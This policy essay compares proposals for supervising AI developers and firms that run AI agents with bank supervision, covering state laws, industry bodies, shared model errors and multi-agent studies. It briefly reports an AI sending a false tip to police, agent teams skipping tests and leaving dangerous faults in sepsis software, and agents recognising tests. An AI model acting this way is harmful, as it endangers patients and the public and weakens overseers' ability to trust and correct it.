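California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of AI models. The office receives these summaries, which are not public, but the law does not give it a general right to demand other information.

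New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), which is less than an average day's revenue for any developer the law covers.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that it would be overseen by a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish an annual report. Its staff could learn a lot from the department's examiners, which makes New York the most likely of the three states to develop real supervision. But the Act mostly requires disclosure, and it does not create standing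 teams of examiners with the access to records and staff that bank examiners have.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028 it will also require each large developer to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor sees unpublished records, as a supervisor does, but cannot order a company to change anything.

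| Law | Who sees unpublished information | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Officials, in reports the law specifies | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the department that supervises banks | Mainly disclosure, with an office that could grow into a supervisor |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors, once a year from 2028 | Disclosure and audit |

The European Union's AI Office comes closer to supervision than any of them, because it can demand documents and evaluate AI models itself.

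None of the three state laws covers a retailer or hospital that runs agents on a rented AI model. The laws cover developers that run their own agents, but only for very serious dangers. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police fell far below that threshold, so Anthropic would almost certainly not have had to report it as a critical safety incident.

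### The case for supervising developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve the goal. He thinks the most advanced AI developers meet these conditions. The technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so strict rules might turn out to be costly and unnecessary.

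Under Wills's plan, a law would require companies to accept supervision before training an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on each developer's work, tests and safety measures. They could then ask for more documents or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to an AI model or, in an extreme case, withdraw the developer's licence.

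They would also learn about AI models that a developer uses internally but has not announced. A supervisor who knew that a new model was unusually good at hacking could delay its release for a month while hospitals and power companies repaired their systems.

Supporters of continuous supervision by a dedicated team also argue that the only two US industries with such teams, banking and nuclear power, share five features. Firms have strong reasons to get around fixed rules. They are too complicated for an outsider to understand from standard reports. Danger can develop quickly, between scheduled visits. Accidents are costly enough to justify the expense of supervision, and there are few enough firms to make it affordable. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, eight banking groups under the Federal Reserve's most intensive supervision and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025),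 five to ten frontier AI developers. There are far too many deployers for such supervision to be affordable.

The argument about speed is strongest for developers, because they may use a new AI model for months before releasing it, often to help build the next one. A test shortly before release would come too late to catch a problem during that time. But the overall argument generalises from banking and nuclear power, which may have dedicated inspectors partly because bank runs and nuclear accidents frighten voters. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk of core damage, and banks have capital ratios, but nobody has agreed on a comparable measure for AI. Supporters reply that this is a reason to rely on judgement instead of rules. They are right, but the lack of a measure also makes it harder to tell whether a supervisor's judgement is good.

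In May 2026, Wharton School professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) argued for bank-style supervision in The Wall Street Journal. *Experts Everywhere*, a hostile blog post, quotes several of their main points. Conti-Brown and Werbach write that banks are "too dynamic for one-time approval" and argue that the most advanced AI developers are similar. Industry fees could pay for a new supervisor. The president would choose its leaders with the Senate's approval and could dismiss them, but its expert staff would be protected from day-to-day political pressure.

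The cost would be modest. The New York Fed's supervisory teams for its largest firms averaged 22 people in 2014, counting specialists. Teams of that size for eight AI developers would require 176 people. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $53 million a year, or $6.6 million per developer. That is 1.3 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and much less for the leading developers.

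### An industry-run body

The main rival proposal is a body that AI companies would fund and largely run. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and checks whether they obey them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA.

Mark Thomas proposed a version for AI in April 2026 in an article for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Congress would create a new federal agency and require every AI company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join an industry body under that agency. The body would deal with catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or attack power grids. In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model*, he suggests the body could require that experts try to make an AI model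 misbehave before its release.

Google adopted the structure in June and named its version a "FARO" (Thomas, 2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called on 14 July for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Hassabis wanted it to be working before the end of the year. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, also supported a FINRA for AI, but by early December Congress had not passed a law to create one.

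An industry body could pay its examiners far more than a government agency can, and it could draw on people who already understand AI models. Without a law, however, a developer that disliked a finding could leave.

Compulsory membership would not settle who controls an AI supervisory body. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, object in general to developers assessing themselves. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so its budget depends little on most of them. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide 20 per cent of its funding, a larger share than Washington Mutual contributed to its lenient supervisor's fee income.

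The same worry applies less strongly to Conti-Brown and Werbach's industry fees. If the law sets the fee and a developer cannot switch to another supervisor, the developer cannot credibly threaten to stop paying. But developers might also help choose the people who decide what an industry-run body examines. Strong government oversight of the body would reduce this danger, but the overseeing agency would then need many of the experts the industry body was supposed to supply.

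Open Banker, a financial policy publication, discusses a role for self-regulatory bodies in implementing rules on banks' own generative and agentic AI. This approach would cover organizations that deploy AI, but only in banking.

### Approval before release

Another option is to evaluate each AI model before its release, much as drug regulators do with new medicines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan to require evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. It points out that the evaluators could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The evaluators' capacity would therefore limit the strength of the requirement.

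If five developers each released eight new versions a year, the agency would have 40 to evaluate. With four teams, each taking six weeks per evaluation, it could finish about 34. The other six would reach the public without a completed evaluation, and a developer that expected an unfavorable result would have a reason to release its model when the evaluators were busiest.

Letting officials block a release would fix this but make delays more expensive. Approval is most useful for dangers present in the model itself, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon, and less useful for those that depend on the deployer. A supervisor could require approval for a few of the most dangerous capabilities and watch the rest continuously.

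| Proposal | Who would do the work | Firms it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wills | Government supervisors | Frontier developers |
| Conti-Brown and Werbach | A government supervisor funded by industry | Frontier developers |
| Thomas, Google and Hassabis | An industry body under federal oversight | Frontier developers |
| Approval before release | Government evaluators | Developers of new AI models |
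| Self-regulation of banks' AI | Existing or new financial industry bodies | Banks that deploy AI |

Most of these proposals would not cover the retailer, the travel agency and the hospital group in the earlier examples. A developer's supervisor could still help them indirectly by requiring the developer to warn customers before each update and to keep old versions available for a year. Deployers could then test the new version and investigate faults in the old one.

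### Leaks

A supervisor that can see every developer's secrets is an obvious target for spies. *Experts Everywhere* argues that AI software is too important to share with officials, because the American government is bad at keeping Chinese hackers out and its employees leak. Bank supervisors already face this danger. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had gained access to its employees' email, including sensitive information about banks' finances.

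Bank supervisors have since become more careful with sensitive data. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the American agencies will restrict how they send and store the most sensitive information, partly by reading it at the bank. The agencies will also tell a bank within 72 hours if someone compromises its data.

Prompt notice would help little if a thief had copied an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because the developer could not get the copy back. Supervisors should therefore examine the weights only on the developer's own computers. They could answer most questions about agents from incident reports and logs, without the weights. Logs may contain customers' private messages, so supervisors should read them on the firm's systems too.

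### Mission creep and arbitrary power

Wills warns that a supervisor may be given so many responsibilities that it neglects the most serious risks. For example, Congress might create an agency to prevent AI from helping terrorists, then tell it to deal with chatbots' advice to teenagers after a scandal, and later with biased hiring software. Each addition is reasonable, but if the agency moves 60 of its 176 people to the new subjects, it loses about a third of the staff working on the original danger.

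Wills wants the law to define the remit clearly and leave other problems to other regulators. This works only if those regulators exist and have enough power. Otherwise legislators will keep turning to the one agency that already has experts and access to the companies.

Discretion lets supervisors respond to new dangers, but it also lets them treat similar companies differently. A president who can dismiss the agency's leaders might use the agency to punish a developer for political reasons, for example by delaying the company's next release. Requiring the agency to give written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would help. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* explains how courts have dealt with a similar problem at FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to rules that let FINRA expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed the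 rules, and in April 2026 another court rejected a broader challenge to its powers.

The article also suggests that any compulsory industry body for AI should expire after five years unless Congress renews it. The body would then have to show that it was useful, and Congress would have a natural time to remove tasks the body should never have taken on. But powerful developers could simply wait for it to expire, or lobby against renewal after a few quiet years.

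*Experts Everywhere* also cites the 2023 bank failures as evidence against examiners. That is fair criticism of those examiners, but it does not outweigh the studies of examination described earlier.

### Small firms

Complying with a supervisor is a relatively small burden for a large company, but could take up much of a start-up's time. Large developers may welcome expensive rules that keep competitors out. The proposals and laws therefore mostly exempt smaller companies, with thresholds based on revenue, computing power or research spending. Wills also points out that supervision can start with light reporting and become stricter only if officials find a serious problem.

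Size is a fairly good guide to which developers to supervise, because the most capable AI models usually cost a great deal to train, but it is a poor guide for deployers. A payroll company with 12 employees could rent an advanced AI model and run agents that can redirect the wages of 40,000 people, while a supermarket chain with billions in revenue might use agents only to write recipes. A threshold for deployers would have to depend on what their agents have permission to do and how many people those agents could harm.

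## How firms that run AI agents differ from banks

The Federal Reserve gives its fullest supervision to only eight banking groups. By contrast, a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 1.5 million of the country's roughly six million businesses with employees. Many only use AI to draft text or answer questions, but if one in 20 had agents that can change something outside the firm, such as a payment or an appointment, there would be 75,000 deployers. Giving each a team of 22 examiners, like the New York Fed's teams for its largest banks, would take 1.65 million examiners.

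A supervisor would therefore have to choose which deployers to watch continuously. The table compares some imaginary ones.

| Deployer | Money its agents move in a day | Worst thing they can do | People they affect in a day |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Commodity trader | $500 million | Lose the owners' money | 30 |
| Payroll company | $8 million | Send wages to the wrong account | 4,000 |
| Hospital group | None | Postpone urgent treatment | 3,000 |
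| Dental surgery | None | Postpone urgent treatment | 20 |
| Recipe website | None | Suggest a bad dinner | 2 million |

Ranking these firms by money would overlook the hospital group and put the trader first, even though the trader's owners would bear most of the losses. Ranking them by the number of people affected would put the recipe website first. Ranking them by permissions alone would give the dental surgery the same rank as the hospital group. Combining permissions with the number of people at risk, as suggested earlier, would put the payroll company and the hospital group at the top.

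Suppose the supervisor assigned six people to each of the 100 most dangerous deployers, examined another 5,000 every two years, and examined a random 1 per cent of the rest each year. If each examination took three people two weeks, the supervisor would need about 1,000 examiners, compared with more than 5,000 at the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Most deployers would rarely meet an examiner, so for them the system would be more like workplace safety inspection than bank supervision.

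Firms would try to stay below any threshold, much as banks wrote credit lines of 364 days to stay under a one-year threshold. A payroll company could split its agents between two subsidiaries, so the supervisor should count a whole corporate group as one deployer.

### Suppliers that many firms share

There are many deployers, but most rent AI models from a few developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 per cent. A flaw in one developer's model could quickly affect every application built on it. Examining these three developers would therefore reveal a lot about thousands of deployers that no examiner will visit.

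Financial supervisors in Europe already oversee some shared suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities used these registers to assess how much each supplier mattered to the financial system, whether firms relied on it for critical work and how easily they could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can now demand information from each of these suppliers, carry out inspections and issue recommendations.

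In Britain, the Treasury designates some suppliers as "critical third parties", usually on regulators' advice (FCA, *Critical third parties*). It designated the first four, all cloud companies, in July 2026. It added five more suppliers in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). British regulators can set and enforce rules for these suppliers, but only for the services on which the financial system depends (HM Treasury, 2024). The British and European overseers have agreed to share information (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

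Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. A developer might win banks as customers more easily if officials had already inspected it.

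For now, the burden falls on the banks. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) notes that a recent statement by the European authorities about the most advanced AI imposes no new legal duties on AI developers.

A register like DORA's would have shown that the 40 freight companies all relied on the same backup provider. But it would have to trace each supplier's own suppliers. If 30 insurers buy claims software from ten companies, and all ten build it on one AI model, a list of direct contracts would show the ten companies but not the model that all 30 insurers depend on.

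These regimes have two limits for AI agents. They cover suppliers to financial firms, so they would not reach an AI model that is critical only to hospitals. They also developed mainly to keep services running, but an AI model could wrongly reject claims at 30 insurers without ever going offline. The FCA thinks the British regime is broad enough to deal with this second problem. Pinsent Masons' *AI providers could face UK financial services regulation* quotes the FCA as saying that the regime could cover problems such as biased data in a widely used AI model.

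### Errors that AI models share

A firm that uses two developers' AI models has some protection if one of them breaks down, but less against mistakes, because different developers' models often make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. Some of the answers may also have been in that data, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

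GPT-4o is now old, but better models may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

Correlation matters because independent errors tend to cancel out, while shared ones do not. If *n* agents make errors of typical size *σ*, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical size of their average error is

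*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If the errors of 100 agents are independent, their average error is typically a tenth the size of one agent's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.78, it is 88 per cent the size, and even a million agents would barely reduce it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) similarly argues that sharing an AI model sets a minimum for the average loss in the worst cases, however many agents there are.

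Measured agreement can exaggerate the problem, however. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that AI models will agree more than chance predicts if some questions are simply harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they should agree 68 per cent of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If half the questions are easy, and two AI models each get 99 per cent of those right and 61 per cent of the hard ones, the models will agree about 75 per cent of the time even if their errors are independent within each group. A supervisor should therefore compare models on cases of similar difficulty.

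The harm from shared errors also depends on whether people can go elsewhere. Suppose ten insurers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of claims. A customer has only one insurer, so 5 per cent of claimants lose out whether or not the insurers share an AI model. A job applicant, however, may apply to ten employers with the same error rate. If the employers' errors are independent, almost nobody will receive ten wrong rejections, but if all ten use the same AI model, up to 5 per cent of applicants could.

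In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing one algorithm makes widespread exclusion more likely. They could be right in practice if different companies' AI models already make most of the same mistakes, because replacing them with a single model would then change little.

Shared errors are another reason for horizontal examinations. A supervisor could send the same 1,000 test cases to agents at 30 firms and look for cases that most of the agents got wrong. A single firm could not do this, because it cannot see how its competitors' agents behave.

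### Agents that interact

Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The agents were told to write a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

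Teams of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents running on the same model. The gap was only 3 points when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program and less likely to fix a dangerous fault if they found one. These differences accounted for about 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents, although they explained the results on the news task less clearly. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and make one agent responsible for the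 safety of the whole program. The study used only versions of Claude, so other developers' agents might behave differently.

Based on this result, an examiner could ask a deployer which person or agent is responsible for a team's combined work, and could test the team as a whole.

Agents that belong to different firms or people are harder to examine. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a fully booked clinic where urgent patients needed appointments. In the harder version, where information about each patient arrived over several calls, one Claude Opus 5 agent handling all the patients succeeded in 84.6 per cent of cases, but separate agents for each patient succeeded in only 70.2 per cent. In 80 per cent of the cases where the separate agents missed a patient's deadline, at least one of them had all the facts showing the patient was urgent.

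In another simulation, friends' agents placed group food orders and booked trips. They often completed an order before reading a message about what one of the friends wanted. When the researchers reran failed attempts with Opus 5, 45.5 per cent succeeded without any change, and 73.1 per cent succeeded when the ordering system made agents read their messages before paying.

A bank-style examiner who visited each agent's deployer separately could miss these failures. The examiner would do better to examine the system where the agents interact, such as the clinic's booking system or the food-delivery platform. The system's operator can impose a check on every agent that uses it, whoever deployed the agent. Financial supervisors do something similar when they oversee stock exchanges and payment systems as well as the banks that use them.

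Agents can also interfere with each other without communicating. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that crowded into the same choice when they had the same information. Giving each agent a different number helped groups running on Gemini, which then completed an average of 7.25 out of a possible eight jobs, up from 5.04. It did not help agents running on Haiku, which kept making the same choice. The random delays suggested earlier for personal agents' bank transfers might therefore work better with some AI models than with others.

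Rules that are sensible for individual decisions can still produce a bad overall result. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) considers lenders that subtract points from applicants' scores when they have little information about them. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same true score of 700, but those with long credit histories lose 10 points and those with short ones lose 40. If the pass mark is 680, every lender accepts the first group and rejects the second. Each lender treats people with the same final score equally, so an examiner who checked only for that would find nothing wrong. A single lender could cause the same problem, but it is worse if every lender follows the same rule, because the rejected applicants cannot borrow elsewhere.

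### Supervision at machine speed

An AI agent can act much faster than an official can call a meeting. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that this speed could make human supervision of finance ineffective. Banks' AI systems could react to a shock within seconds and set off a mass sell-off like the one described earlier, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

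Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to develop their own AI and connect it directly to banks' AI. Before a shock happens, officials could then ask how a bank's system would respond to it. In a crisis, the authorities' lending facilities would lend automatically, without waiting for a committee to decide.

Automatic support from a central bank could prevent some panics. Danielsson (2025) suggests in the conference slides *AI and financial stability* that if a central bank promises to step in when prices fall by a certain amount, trading systems will not coordinate on strategies that pay off only if prices fall further. He admits that a poorly designed facility would invite gaming. Suppose a central bank promises to buy a bond if its price falls from $92 to $90, and a fund expects the bond to be worth $70 next week. The fund could sell a few bonds to push the price down to $90, then sell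 the rest to the central bank, leaving the public with the loss.

An authority's AI may also share the banks' blind spots, a problem discussed earlier for log-screening tools. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) recommend using several AI engines from different suppliers, trained on different data. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that using different suppliers would not be enough on its own.

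False alarms are another danger. Suppose an authority's AI checks 1,000 deployers every minute and can pause their agents without asking anyone. At 1.44 million checks a day, one mistake per million checks would wrongly pause a deployer's agents about ten times a week. The authority's connection to the deployers would also attract attackers, because someone who took control of it could switch off agents at all 1,000 firms.

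Most deployers could get the benefits of speed without such a connection. The online retailer's cap of 1,000 refunds a day, for example, works instantly, even when no official is on duty. The supervisor would set the limit and test whether it works, but the retailer's own computers would apply it. Central banks may still need automatic facilities for market crises, since no single firm can stop those.

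Danielsson and Uthemann also object that fines and damage to a bank's reputation do not deter an algorithm, but supervisors would be trying to deter the managers of the firm that runs it. The threat of a fine can lead those managers to limit an agent's permissions, provided they have time to do so before it causes harm.

### No licence to take away

A bank needs a charter before it can open, so supervisors know that it exists. They can also threaten to revoke the charter, which is a powerful last resort. By contrast, anyone can start running AI agents without permission. A developer that rents its model to a deployer at least knows that it has a customer and can cut off access, but the developer of an open-weight model may not even know that the deployer exists.

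A general licence for running agents would be hard to enforce and would burden hundreds of thousands of harmless users. A government could instead require a licence only for dangerous permissions. An agent on a private computer still needs access to a bank account to move money, and to a hospital's system to postpone treatment. A bank could refuse to let a payroll company's agents make payments until the company showed that it had registered with the supervisor. This would cover most honest firms, whichever AI model they used, but criminals could avoid the check by using stolen passwords. The supervisor would leave those criminals to the police, just as bank supervisors do not try to catch every illegal moneylender.

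Open-weight models also help examiners, because a deployer can keep its copy for years and give them the exact version that caused an incident, even if the developer has stopped offering it.

### No single measure of safety

Capital ratios let supervisors compare banks, set a minimum and require action when a bank falls below it. AI agents have no agreed equivalent.

One candidate is a score proposed by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at the Spanish bank Santander. It compares what a group of agents does with what the firm expects it to do. The score is 1 if the two patterns match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common.

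Suppose a retailer expects its agents to answer questions in 90 per cent of runs, issue refunds in 8 per cent and call an employee in 2 per cent. One week, refunds rise to 18 per cent of runs and questions fall to 80 per cent. The score falls only to about 0.98, although refunds have more than doubled. The firm could set a very sensitive alarm, but it would still not know whether the extra refunds were wrong, because customers might have been right to return a faulty kettle.

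No single number can show how well a firm runs its AI agents, so supervisors will have to use several measures, such as the rate of harmful errors and the time it takes to stop an agent. Firms could argue about which measure matters most, and it would be harder to require automatic action. This weakens the case for copying the parts of bank supervision that rely on ratios, but examiners would still be needed to judge each firm.

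### Where agents are easier to supervise

Examiners can test many copies of an AI agent at once. If they gave a hospital group's agent 10,000 test cases that take three minutes each, one copy would need almost three weeks, while 500 copies could finish in an hour. The agent may recognise that it is being tested, but examiners can try many versions of a case and see which details change its behaviour.

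Firms can test a remedy in the same way. In the simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients that day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the scenarios, the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent without these instructions.

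Agents are also easier to pause than banks, although Danielsson is right that a firm may come to depend on them too much to switch them off. Supervisors could prevent some of this dependence by making important deployers pause their agents for a few hours each year. If a hospital group could not manage without its agents during a pause at a quiet time, it would have to train more staff before it faced an emergency without them.

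The greatest advantage of supervising AI agents rather than banks is that a correction can reach every copy of a model at once. Washington Mutual would have had to change the habits of thousands of employees to fix its lending. If 30 insurers rent the same faulty AI model, its developer could correct it for all of them in one night. But the update could also introduce a new fault at all 30, so the developer should release it in stages. Insurers that run their own copies of an open-weight model would each have to install the correction, and a supervisor would need to check that they had.
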